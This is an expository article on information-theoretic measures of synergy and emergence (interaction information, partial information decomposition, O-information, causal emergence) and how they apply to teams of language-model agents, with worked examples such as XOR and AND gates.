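# Information-theoretic measures of synergy and emergence in groups of AI agents

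## What it means for a group to compute something no member does

Information-theoretic measures of synergy and emergence estimate how much more the behaviour of a group's members reveals about an outcome when taken together than when taken member by member. Researchers calculate them from a record of what each member did and what happened next. The mathematics goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. Neuroscientists have long applied it to groups of neurons, but its use on AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act over many steps and often in teams, is recent. Developers often describe such teams as more than the sum of their parts, usually without measuring whether they are. Some people who study AI risk have a further reason to want a measurement because of the patchwork AGI hypothesis, the idea that general capability could first appear across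 a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

### Two bits and a match

Suppose two agents, A and B, each draw a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, without seeing the other's draw. A result Y is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. An observer who learns only one of the bits can predict Y no better than before, because the other bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who learns both bits knows Y for certain. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) treats it as the canonical example of synergy. Synergy is information about a target, here Y, that is available only from several sources taken together, here the two bits.

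Putting numbers on the example requires a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a variable Y is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the values Y can take and p(y) is the probability of each. For the match result this comes to ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 bit. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain a bit as one yes/no question: entropy is the average number of such questions that someone would need to pin the variable down. Two independent fair bits have an entropy of 2. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0, and then nothing can carry information about it. That last property has an awkward consequence for groups of agents. A team that succeeds every single time leaves no variation in success to account for, so with success as the target, any measure built on mutual information will return zero for it.

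Mutual information is the uncertainty that knowledge of one variable removes from another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Values between the extremes are the normal case. Timme and Lapish describe a pair of coins, each fair on its own, in which the second lands the same way as the first 80% of the time. Seeing one coin leaves a little over 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the mutual information is a little under 0.3 bits. For the two agents the values are whole numbers. A's bit leaves the full bit of uncertainty about Y, so I(A;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0, and I(B;Y) = 0 as well. Both bits together leave none, so I(A,B;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1. An analyst who compared each agent with the result separately would find no relationship at all.

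Conditional mutual information is the information that one variable adds when another is already in hand:

I(B;Y|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,B).

In the example this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. B's bit alone gives no information about Y, but it gives a full bit to someone who already has A's. By the chain rule of information, I(A,B;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y|A), or 1 = 0 + 1. Conditioning can also reduce mutual information. If three coins always land alike, any two of them share 1 bit, which falls to 0 once the third is known, because the third coin already determines the other two. Timme and Lapish compare this with a case where a third coin shows heads whenever at least one of two independent coins does. The two independent coins share no information on their own, but they share 0.19 bits once the third is known.

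Agents act in rounds, so the measures for groups mostly include a time delay. Time-delayed mutual information, I(X(t); Y(t+d)), relates a source at time t to a target d steps later. Suppose both agents draw new bits every round, and a referee posts whether the bits match one round after each draw. At a delay of one round, A's bit alone carries 0 bits of information about the posted result, and the two agents' bits together carry 1. At a delay of two rounds, even the pair carries 0, because the posted result depends on newer draws. An analyst who assumed the wrong delay would miss the relationship, so Timme and Lapish recommend trying several delays when the true one is unknown. The delay puts the variables in temporal order but doesn't establish that one causes the other, because an unrecorded third variable may drive both.

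### Copies, and mixtures that cancel

If both agents hold the same random bit and Y equals that bit, then I(A;Y) = 1 and I(B;Y) = 1. I(A,B;Y) is also 1, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Griffith and Koch use this copy case as their example of redundancy, which is information about a target that each of several sources carries on its own. Joint mutual information is also 1 bit in the XOR case, so it cannot alone distinguish a group in which every member has the answer from a group in which no member does.

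The oldest attempt to tell such cases apart with a single number is interaction information, which McGill introduced in 1954:

I(A;Y|B) − I(A;Y), which equals I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y).

It scores +1 bit for XOR and −1 bit for the copies. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that with two sources the quantity equals synergy minus redundancy, so a system with plenty of both can score zero. Many researchers have read a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, which assumes that a system has only one of the two. According to *Multivariate information measures* (2011), the literature often simply calls the quantity "synergy".

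Griffith and Koch build such a system by combining the two cases. The target consists of a letter and a digit. Each source alone gives the letter, but both are needed to determine the digit. The system has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, which cancel to give an interaction information of 0. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) gives a distribution of eight equally likely outcomes whose interaction information is also 0. In another of Griffith and Koch's examples, the target again has two bits, but each source provides a different one, so there is no redundancy or synergy.

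| Case (all values in bits) | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Copy and XOR overlaid | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer split between the agents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The overlaid case and the split case have the same values in every column, although one contains 1 bit of synergy and the other contains none. No formula that uses only these mutual informations can distinguish them. An analyst also needs a definition of when two sources carry the *same* information, not just the same amount. Partial information decomposition, which divides joint information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, is built around such a definition.

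Cancellation between synergy and redundancy is harder to notice when it is partial than when it leaves zero. In a small three-outcome example from Williams and Beer, the interaction information is about −0.25 bits, which is usually read as redundancy. By their own measure, the system has 0.58 bits of redundancy but also 0.33 bits of synergy, which the negative value gives no sign of. With three sources, the sign no longer reliably distinguishes synergy from redundancy. Williams and Beer show that the interaction information is +1 bit both when the parity of three random bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) determines the target, which is pure synergy, and when the three sources are exact copies of the target, which is pure redundancy.

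Some authors use a variant of interaction information called co-information, which has the opposite sign when the number of variables is odd, so with three variables a positive co-information points to redundancy. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) points out that interaction information is symmetric, meaning it has the same value whichever of the three variables an analyst treats as the output. Synergy, however, depends on that choice. In Williams and Beer's three-outcome example, the two sources have a third of a bit of synergy about the target, but swapping the target with one source reduces the synergy to zero.

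### From a group of agents to a set of variables

All of these formulas take probabilities as inputs, but a group of agents produces a log, so researchers have to decide which log entries to treat as variables. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) gives an example of these decisions, using a guessing game played by groups of language-model agents.

In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the proposals add up to a hidden number. The agents do not see each other's proposals or know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all of them respond to "too high" by lowering their proposals by the same amount, the total falls too low, so groups of identical agents tend to swing back and forth. Groups do better if some members adjust their proposals while others keep theirs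 the same.

Riedl treats the individual agents as the parts. For each agent and round, he records the agent's guess minus an equal share of the hidden number. If three agents guess 12, 9 and 14 and the hidden number is 30, he records +2, −1 and +4. He also records a macro signal, which is a single variable computed from the states of all members. Here it is the group's total error, +5 in this example. In one test the target is the macro signal one round later, and in another it is the joint next state of a pair of agents. Riedl then sorts the values of each variable into two classes, low and high, so that he can estimate probabilities by counting how often each combination occurs over the rounds of a game.

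Another analyst could have made almost all of these decisions differently. Riedl and Rosas (2026) concede in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the theory does not specify the parts, the target or the timescale. They want analysts to justify each choice and test whether the result holds under an alternative.

The choice of target deserves the most suspicion, because a badly chosen target can produce synergy without any coordination. Two fair coins tossed in different cities carry exactly 1 bit of synergy about whether they match, only because the observer hass defined a target that depends on both. Riedl and Rosas restrict the term emergence to synergy about task-relevant outcomes, which guards against targets that an analyst thinks up afterwards. This restriction does not by itself show that the agents produced the dependence by responding to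 one another. Showing that requires a comparison with data in which the coordination is absent. For agents, as for neurons, the size of a value also does not show how it came about. Timme and Lapish note that finding 0.05 bits of information between two neurons establishes that their activities are related to some extent, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other.

### What people mean by "emergence"

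The word has at least three meanings in AI research, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

One sense of "emergence" concerns single language models. A larger version of a model may manage tasks that smaller versions failed. Jason Wei and colleagues described such "emergent abilities" in 2022, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that sudden jumps in performance can be artefacts of the scoring metric. This sense does not involve a group, and the dispute over metrics has no direct bearing on the measures discussed here.

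Another sense is team gain, which is how much better a group performs than its best member working alone. Builders of multi-agent systems often mean this when they speak of emergence or synergy. The remaining sense is informational, meaning that the members jointly carry information that none of them carries alone.

The same team gain can occur with or without synergy, as the cases in the table show. Suppose the group's task is to name the target. In the XOR case, an agent with only its own bit is right half the time. In the split case, an agent knows one of the two bits and must guess the other, so it is also right half the time. The pair is always right in both cases, so the team gain is the same, but the synergy is 1 bit in the XOR case and 0 in the split case. Riedl calls "synergy or complementarity" a prerequisite for beating a solo agent, and the split case meets it through complementarity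 alone.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a group can show synergy without outperforming a single agent. In the XOR case, one agent that received both bits would do as well as the pair. Riedl states that his experiments do not attempt to show that a team outperforms a single agent at the guessing game; he looks for synergy among agents who already have to work as a group. Riedl and Rosas would like the informational sense to become the common standard for all claims of emergence in AI. They argue that without a shared criterion, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. That is a reasonable case for a shared vocabulary, but the informational test still cannot replace running the best member alone and comparing scores.

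Researchers who try to measure what a group has beyond its members follow one of three approaches. The synergy school, which includes Riedl and Rosas, looks for information about an outcome or the group's future that no member carries on its own. A second school builds on 2013 work by Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. It tests whether a coarser description of a system, one that lumps many detailed states together, captures stronger causal relations than the detailed description. The outcome-based school compares what different coalitions of members achieve, without measuring information.

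## Dividing information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Interaction information cannot separate synergy from redundancy because it measures only the difference between them. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, gives each a separate term. For two sources A and B and a target Y, the four terms are redundancy (Red), the unique information of each source (Unq), and synergy (Syn).

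### Three equations and four unknowns

The parts have to add up to quantities that an analyst can calculate from the probabilities alone:

I(A;Y) = Red + Unq(A)

I(B;Y) = Red + Unq(B)

I(A,B;Y) = Red + Unq(A) + Unq(B) + Syn

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) illustrates the parts with a target Y of three random bits. Source A has the first bit, the second bit and an encrypted copy of the third. Source B has the second bit and the decryption key. The second bit is redundant, the first is unique to A, and the third is synergistic, because neither the encrypted copy nor the key alone reveals anything about it. I(A;Y) is 2 bits, I(B;Y) is 1 and I(A,B;Y) is 3. Setting Red, Unq(A) and Syn to 1 bit each and Unq(B) to 0 satisfies all three equations.

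Other values also fit the equations, such as half a bit of redundancy, one and a half bits unique to A, half a bit unique to B and half a bit of synergy. Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so PID needs one further definition, usually of redundancy, and the other parts then follow by subtraction. The equations do determine synergy minus redundancy, which equals the interaction information whichever definition is chosen. If one definition gives a tenth of a bit more redundancy than another, it must therefore also give a tenth of a bit more synergy and a tenth of a bit less unique information in each source.

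If no part can be negative, the equations also set lower and upper bounds on synergy. The lower bound is the interaction information, or zero if that is negative. The upper bound is I(A,B;Y) minus the larger of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y), which is the information the pair provides about Y beyond what its more informative member provides alone. In the encrypted-bit example, synergy can be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit.

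### The lattice for larger groups

Suppose three agents each hold one share of a password. Any two shares are enough to reconstruct it, but one share alone reveals nothing about it. The information is synergistic, because no single agent has it, and also redundant, because each of the three pairs does. The four parts used for two agents (one redundant, two unique and one synergistic) are therefore not enough to describe three.

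Williams and Beer label each part with the smallest groups of sources that give access to it. The password belongs to the part {12}{13}{23}, which agents 1 and 2 can access together, as can 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The label {1}{23} is for information that agent 1 has on its own and that agents 2 and 3 can also work out together. No group in a label may contain another, because the larger group would add nothing. For example, {1}{12} would mean the same as {1}.

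Three sources allow 18 such labels. Seven involve only single sources: {1}, {2} and {3} for unique information, {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {2}{3} for information that two sources share, and {1}{2}{3} for information that all three share. Another four, {12}, {13}, {23} and {123}, stand for synergy that only those particular sources can supply together. The remaining seven mix redundancy with synergy: {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12}, {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {13}{23} and {12}{13}{23}, which is the label from the password example.

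The labels form a lattice, a partial ranking in which one label lies below another if every group in the higher label contains some group from the lower one. For instance, {1}{23} lies below {12}{13}{23}, because any two agents either include agent 1 or are agents 2 and 3. Suppose a redundancy function I∩ gives, for each label α, the total information that all of its groups have in common. That total includes everything further down, so the part Π(α) that belongs to the label itself is what remains after subtraction:

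Π(α) = I∩(α) − Σ Π(β), with the sum over all labels β below α.

An analyst calculates the parts from the bottom of the lattice upwards. With two sources, the bottom label, {1}{2}, is the redundancy. Subtracting it from each source's mutual information gives the two unique parts, and subtracting all three from the joint information gives the synergy, as in the equations above. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, stress that the lattice provides this structure without determining the values of the parts. Those values depend on the choice of I∩.

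The number of parts grows rapidly with the number of sources, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. For eight sources, Williams and Beer give a count of more than 5 × 10²². Riedl and Rosas regard the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables, and Riedl's guessing-game groups had ten agents. One workaround is to decompose every pair or triplet of agents and aggregate the results. Ten agents make 45 pairs, which is manageable, but an analysis of pairs misses synergy that needs three members. For example, if the target is the parity of three agents' random bits, no pair of agents carries any information about it.

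### Rival ways to fix the missing value

Williams and Beer supplied a redundancy function along with the lattice. It starts from individual outcomes of the target. The specific information that a source X gives about an outcome y is the average amount by which X reduces the surprise at y:

I(Y=y; X) = Σ p(x|y) [log₂(1/p(y)) − log₂(1/p(y|x))],

where the sum runs over the values x of the source. Their redundancy takes the smallest specific information that any source gives about each outcome, and averages over the outcomes:

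I_min = Σ p(y) · min{I(Y=y; A), I(Y=y; B)}.

Their three-outcome example shows how this works. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of three software modules. Agent A can test only module 1, and agent B only module 2. If the fault is in module 1, A's test identifies it and gives log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of information. B's test only rules out module 2, which gives 0.58 bits. If the fault is in module 2, the values are swapped, and if it is in module 3, each test gives 0.58 bits. The smaller value is 0.58 bits for every outcome, so the redundancy is 0.58 bits. Each agent has 0.33 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.33 bits are synergy.

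Minimum mutual information (MMI) takes the minimum only once, after the averaging:

Red = min{I(A;Y), I(B;Y)}.

In the fault example, each agent has 0.92 bits of information about the fault, so MMI sets the redundancy at 0.92 bits, the unique information at zero and the synergy at 0.67 bits, twice the Williams-Beer value. MMI treats the two tests as fully redundant because they give equal amounts of information, even though they test different modules. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) traces MMI to Barrett's work on variables with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. For Gaussian variables, with two sources and a single-variable target, MMI agrees with several rival measures. Riedl and Rosas concede that it may not be appropriate outside the Gaussian case, though it still gives an upper bound on redundancy. Since redundancy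 and synergy rise together, it also gives an upper bound on synergy. Riedl used MMI for his agents with two-class variables, which are not Gaussian, so his synergy values are best read as upper bounds.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, began with unique information instead. Their idea comes from decisions. Imagine one person who sees only A and another who sees only B, each choosing an action whose reward depends on Y. If the person with A can never expect to do better than the person with B, whatever the rewards, then A has no unique information relative to B. How well each person can do depends on how A goes with Y and how B goes with Y, but not on how A goes with B. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require redundancy and unique information to depend only on those two pairings. Their definition is

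Unq(A) = min over Q of I_Q(A;Y|B),

where Q ranges over all joint distributions with the same A–Y and B–Y pairings as the real one. In other words, the analyst searches through alternative worlds in which each source is related to the target just as it really is, and picks the one in which A adds least to B.

In the fault example, the search has only one candidate, because the location of the fault determines both test results. Each test adds 0.67 bits to the other, all of it unique. The redundancy is 0.25 bits and the synergy is zero.

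Researchers now apply this definition to language models. Halder and colleagues use it to detect reasoning steps that repeat earlier ones, by checking whether a step's information about the final answer is mostly redundant with what came before. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, treat an image and a question as the two sources and a model's answer as the target. Across 26 models, the share of synergy was much higher on a benchmark of general visual reasoning than on one of medical knowledge. The researchers had to train neural networks to carry out the minimisation because their sources were high-dimensional representations rather than single bits.

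Synergistic disclosure, which Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed in 2020, defines synergy directly. Liardi and colleagues trace the idea to research on data privacy. Suppose someone wants to publish a message V computed from A and B together, possibly with some added randomness, without revealing anything about either of them individually. Synergy is the most that such a message could reveal about the target:

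Syn = max I(V;Y), over all messages V computed from A and B with I(V;A) = 0 and I(V;B) = 0.

When the target is the XOR of two random bits, the message can be the XOR, which gives no information about either bit on its own. The synergy is therefore the full 1 bit, as it is under every other definition here. In the fault example, no permissible message gives any information about the target, so the synergy is zero.

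### The AND gate

Suppose two reviewers each approve a software release independently with probability ½, and the release goes ahead only if both approve. This is the AND function, for which the definitions give different amounts of redundant, unique and synergistic information.

The release goes ahead a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is ¼ · log₂ 4 + ¾ · log₂(4/3) = 0.811 bits. Both votes together determine the outcome, so I(A,B;Y) is also 0.811 bits. If reviewer A rejects, the outcome is certain. If A approves, the outcome depends on B's vote, which is equally likely to go either way. The average remaining uncertainty is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bits, so A's vote provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the outcome. B's vote provides the same amount.

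MMI sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two reviewers' values. Both are 0.311 bits, so the redundancy is 0.311 bits and neither reviewer has unique information. The synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. The Williams-Beer measure gives the same answer because the two reviewers provide the same specific information about each outcome.

The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues also gives the AND gate 0.5 bits of synergy. Consider an alternative world in which the reviewers always vote alike. Half the time both reject, and half the time both approve and a coin toss decides whether the release goes ahead. Each reviewer's vote has the same relation to the outcome as before, since a rejection still means no release and an approval still means an even chance. But A's vote now adds nothing to B's, so A's unique information is zero. The same argument applies to every non-negative measure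 in which redundancy and unique information depend only on how each vote, taken separately, relates to the outcome, so all such measures must give the AND gate 0.5 bits of synergy.

Synergistic disclosure gives 0.311 bits. It allows only messages that leave an observer thinking each reviewer is equally likely to have approved or rejected, so a message can reveal only whether the votes match. The release does not go ahead if they differ, and goes ahead half the time if they match. Learning whether the votes match therefore reduces uncertainty about the outcome by 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and no permitted message reduces it further.

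The gap of 0.189 bits comes from how the definitions treat a veto. B's vote adds 0.5 bits for someone who already knows A's, and the first three measures count all of it as synergy. But B can block the release alone, so part of what B contributes looks like B's own. A message that revealed a veto would reveal something about an individual vote, which disclosure forbids. For comparison, entering 0.311 bits of synergy into the three equations gives 0.123 bits of redundancy and 0.189 bits of unique information for each reviewer. (Rosas and colleagues use a different lattice, so these are not their own values for the other parts.)

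The next table applies all four definitions to the AND gate, the fault example and the cases from the previous section.

| Synergy (bits) | Range the equations allow | Williams-Beer | MMI | Bertschinger and colleagues | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.189 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| Fault in one of three modules | 0 to 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
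| Copy and XOR overlaid | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer split between the agents | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All the definitions agree on XOR and copy because the equations allow only one answer there. In other cases, they can differ on whether there is any synergy. MMI always gives the largest value the equations allow and, like interaction information, cannot distinguish the overlaid case from the split case.

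The last row is the most troubling for research on agents. Suppose two agents never interact, and each agent's next state is a copy of its present state. If the target is the pair's joint next state, one of the targets Riedl uses, this is the split case, and MMI gives a full bit of synergy. A positive value under MMI is therefore weak evidence of coordination unless the analyst shows that independent but persistent agents would score lower, or that the result holds under a different measure. Riedl and Rosas mention a second redundancy measure and a null model for persistence among the robustness checks on Riedl's experiments.

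### Is synergy well defined?

How to divide the information has been disputed from the beginning. Harder and colleagues (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that the Williams-Beer measure does not fully capture redundancy. Two independent bits share no information, yet the measure assigns them 1 bit of redundancy about a target that consists of both. They proposed an identity axiom, which requires that when the target is a copy of the two sources, their redundancy about it equals the mutual information between them, which is zero for independent bits.

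Rauh and colleagues then proved, in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), that no redundancy function for three or more sources can satisfy both the identity axiom and a set of other conditions that seemed just as reasonable. Williams and Beer had assumed that the order of the sources does not matter, that the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source cannot increase redundancy (and leaves it unchanged if the new source already contains one of the old ones). The remaining condition is that every part be non-negative, which many researchers want because a negative amount of shared information is hard to interpret.

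The counterexample uses two independent random bits and their XOR as sources, with all three together as the target. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits of entropy. Any two sources are independent, so the identity axiom sets their redundancy to zero. However, sources 2 and 3 together determine source 1, so the part {1}{23} must contain 1 bit. By the same reasoning, {2}{13} and {3}{12} contain 1 bit each. All three parts lie below {12}{13}{23} in the lattice, so their 3 bits count toward the information that every pair of sources provides. But each pair provides only 2 bits in total, so the part {12}{13}{23} must be −1 bit.

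One of the conditions must be dropped, and each option has supporters. The simplest option is to reject the identity axiom. In the split case, the target has four equally likely states, and relabelling them from 00, 01, 10 and 11 to four arbitrary letters does not change the probabilities. Without the original labels, it is less obvious that the sources give information about different things. Whatever the true state is, each source rules out two of the three wrong ones, and Finn and Lizier argue that in this respect the sources provide the same information. Others keep the intuition about independent bits and reject the principle that relabelling makes no difference, because they think it matters what the target is made of. Still others accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, which occurs when seeing a source makes the true outcome look less likely.

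Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. Only three of the measures they examine guarantee non-negative parts for three or more sources: the Williams-Beer measure, MMI and a recent measure based on decision theory. All three assign redundancy to independent bits in the split case. The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies more of the proposed axioms than any other, 16 of about 20, but it yields a full decomposition only for two sources. As the theorem implies, no measure for three agents gives both non-negative parts and zero redundancy between independent copies.

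A more basic objection is that no redundancy function can satisfy both the chain rule for mutual information and the conditions that Williams and Beer started from, as Liardi and colleagues prove. The chain rule is one of the defining properties of mutual information. Under this rule, the information about a target with two components equals the information about one component plus the information about the other given the first, whichever component comes first. Matthias and colleagues independently found the same result under slightly weaker assumptions. Two sources are enough to show it, without relabelling or the identity axiom.

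The proof takes two independent random bits, A and B, as sources, with a target made up of A and the XOR of A and B. If the analyst starts with the XOR, the redundancy is 0 because neither source alone provides any information about it. Once the XOR is known, each bit determines the other, so both sources provide the same 1 bit of information about A, and the total redundancy is 1 bit. If the analyst starts with A, the redundancy is 0 because B provides no information about A. Once A is known, source A provides no further information about the XOR, so the redundancy is again 0, and so is the total. The total depends on the order, even though the sources and target are the same. PID is therefore not an extension of classical information theory if such an extension must preserve the theory's core properties.

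Liardi and colleagues reply that redundancy should not be expected to obey the chain rule. Mutual information involves only one source, so relations between sources don't affect it. Redundancy depends on what several sources have in common, and learning part of the target can create or destroy that overlap. Redundancy about a composite target, such as the joint next state of two agents, therefore does not break down into separate contributions from the target's components. Some measures do obey the chain rule, but they violate the rule that adding a source cannot increase redundancy, and they can return negative values.

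Liardi and colleagues argue more broadly that different measures suit different questions. A researcher who studies how a system's components evolve over time may want independent components to have only unique information, and should choose a measure that ensures this. Someone who treats redundant, unique and synergistic information as amounts that could be transmitted needs them to be non-negative. With noisy data and small samples, a measure should not jump when the estimated probabilities change slightly, which rules out several candidates. Liardi and colleagues also distinguish sources that jointly construct the target from sources that are partial observations of it. A measure suited to one case can look defective when judged by the other. The agents in Riedl's game construct the total they are trying to control, whereas the two agents testing software modules observe a fault that was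 already there.

This is a good answer for an analyst who wants to compare groups by a single measure chosen in advance, but it is less useful to anyone who wants a yes-or-no test. Riedl and Rosas use synergy about task-relevant outcomes as their criterion for emergence and call it falsifiable, though they also accept that no measure is universally preferable. In the last row of the table, whether the criterion is met depends on the measure, so a claim of emergence can be falsified only once its author has committed to one. Some claims do not depend on this choice. Whenever interaction information is positive for two sources, the floor on synergy is above zero, so every non-negative decomposition must include some synergy. The AND gate, for example, has at least 0.189 bits. Reporting the floor and the ceiling next to the chosen measure would take almost no extra work, because both are calculated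 from the same three mutual informations.

### Summaries that avoid the choice

For larger groups, researchers often give up on individual parts and calculate one or two totals from entropies alone. The most common is O-information, which for n variables is

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all the variables except Xᵢ)].

A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy does. For three variables, Ω is interaction information with the sign reversed, so XOR scores −1 and copies of one bit score +1. For four variables, Ω still distinguishes parity from copies, but interaction information does not. Three random bits and their parity have an Ω of −2, while four copies of one bit have an Ω of +2.

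The number of entropies in the formula grows only in proportion to the number of variables, so O-information is usable for groups far too large for a full decomposition. However, it measures only the net balance between synergy and redundancy, so the two can cancel, as they do in interaction information. It also treats all variables alike, with none designated as the target. A negative value therefore shows that the group's states depend on one another synergistically, but not that this dependence is related to the task. An analyst can include the outcome as a variable, but the formula gives it no special role.

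Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, keep the target. They looked for totals that come out the same under every redundancy measure that satisfies the lattice equations. (The literature also calls such quantities Shannon invariants.) One of their two totals is the average degree of redundancy:

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

This is the number of individual sources that can provide a typical piece of the information about the target. The reason is a matter of counting. Each I(Xᵢ;Y) is the sum of all the parts that source i can access alone, so adding up these terms counts every part once for each single source that has it. How the information divides among the parts no longer matters. Their other total is the average degree of vulnerability:

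v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all the other sources) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

The measure v̄ is the average number of sources that are indispensable to a piece of information. For three copies of the target, r̄ is 3 and v̄ is 0. For the parity of three bits, r̄ is 0 and v̄ is 3. For the AND gate, r̄ is 0.77 and v̄ is 1.23, regardless of how much synergy one assigns to it. If the parts are non-negative, an r̄ below 1 implies that some of the information is unavailable from any single source, and an r̄ below ½ implies that more than half of it is.

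With three or more sources, r̄ and v̄ measure different things. In the password example, both are 0 because no agent has the password alone and the group can still recover it after losing any one agent. This distinction is useful for groups of agents because information that depends on every member is much easier to disrupt than information that survives the loss of any one member.

Gutknecht and colleagues also tested whether vulnerability predicts real damage. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then switched off single neurons in three of its layers. The network tended to lose more accuracy when the missing neuron contributed more to v̄ (rank correlation 0.72). When they trained a layer with one randomly chosen neuron silenced in every pass, the layer's vulnerability fell about a hundredfold. Removing a neuron from such a layer lowered accuracy by less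 than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. The test used neurons, not agents, but few information measures for either have been checked against what happens when a member is removed.

The averages don't show what mixture of redundant, unique and synergistic information produced them. Gutknecht and colleagues describe four sources, two of which determine one target bit by XOR while the other two are copies of a second target bit. The averages are r̄ = 1 and v̄ = 1, the same as for information that is entirely unique. Calculated separately, they are r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2 for the XOR pair, and r̄ = 2 and v̄ = 0 for the copies. The overlaid and split cases in the table also both have averages of 1 and 1. An analyst who suspects such a mixture can calculate the averages for subgroups, but has to know which subgroups to try.

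Formulas that are easy to compute still need data. Both averages divide by the information that all the sources jointly carry about the target, and O-information requires the joint entropy of all the variables. Ten agents with two possible states each have 1,024 joint states, and researchers often have to estimate the probabilities of these states from a log of far fewer rounds.

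## Emergence as what the whole reveals about its own future

Partial information decomposition becomes a theory of emergence once the sources are the members' present states and the target is their future. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, built the synergy school's main definition this way. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the present states of a group's n members, X their joint state, and V a macro signal that depends only on X. A prime marks the same quantity at a later time, so V′ is the future macro signal. Then V is causally emergent if it has unique information about the group's future, meaning information that no member has on its own:

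Unq(V; X′ | X₁, …, Xₙ taken separately) > 0.

"Causal" here refers to prediction over time, not intervention. If V is causally emergent, it helps to forecast the group, but this doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed V. Rosas and colleagues link this usage to the economist Clive Granger, who held that one series causes another if it improves predictions of the other. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021), a review of the theory, adds that the same formulas can support conclusions about intervention if an experimenter sets the present states and records all the relevant variables. Agents' logs seldom contain all of these variables, since an agent's next move may depend on private reasoning or earlier conversation that wasn't logged.

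### Better than the members one at a time

Anyone who knows the joint state can work out V, and the philosopher Mark Bedau described irreducible causal power in a property of this kind as "uncomfortably like magic". Rosas and colleagues argue that V can still have predictive power of its own, because V depends on the members at a single moment, whereas its predictive power concerns the step from one moment to the next.

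Comparing V with separate members does at least as much to remove the paradox. All the members together always predict the future at least as well as V does. V can outperform them only when they are taken one at a time, or in groups of up to some chosen size k. Emergence of order 1 means that no single member has the predictive information. In a group of ten, emergence of order 9 means that no subset smaller than the whole group has it. The theory does not imply, at any order, that a complete record of the agents would miss something.

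An analyst can test for causal emergence without first choosing a macro signal V. Rosas and colleagues prove that a group has some causally emergent macro signal if and only if its emergence capacity, the synergy Syn(X; X′) that present states carry about the joint future, is above zero. The joint state is itself a candidate for V, and no other candidate can have more unique information. If the emergence capacity is zero, there is therefore no need to search for an emergent signal. However, calculating the capacity requires a redundancy measure and, for large groups, a great deal of data.

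The result also depends on what counts as a part. Mediano and colleagues show this with XOR. Two random bits have 1 bit of synergy about whether they match, but if the analyst describes the same system by the first bit and whether the two match, that information is unique to one part. They consider this dependence desirable because a theory about wholes and parts should give different answers for different parts. In a team of AI agents, this means a macro signal cannot be emergent if one member's state determines it. If the team adds an orchestrator that keeps a running total of the others' work, the total stops being emergent, even if the other agents behave as before.

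### Downward causation and causal decoupling

Suppose ten agents each hold a random bit, and V is the parity of the ten bits. In the next round, agent 1 takes the parity as its new bit while the others toss coins for theirs. V then predicts agent 1's next bit perfectly, although no single agent's current bit predicts it at all. Rosas and colleagues use the term downward causation for cases like this, where a macro signal has unique information about the future of a particular member.

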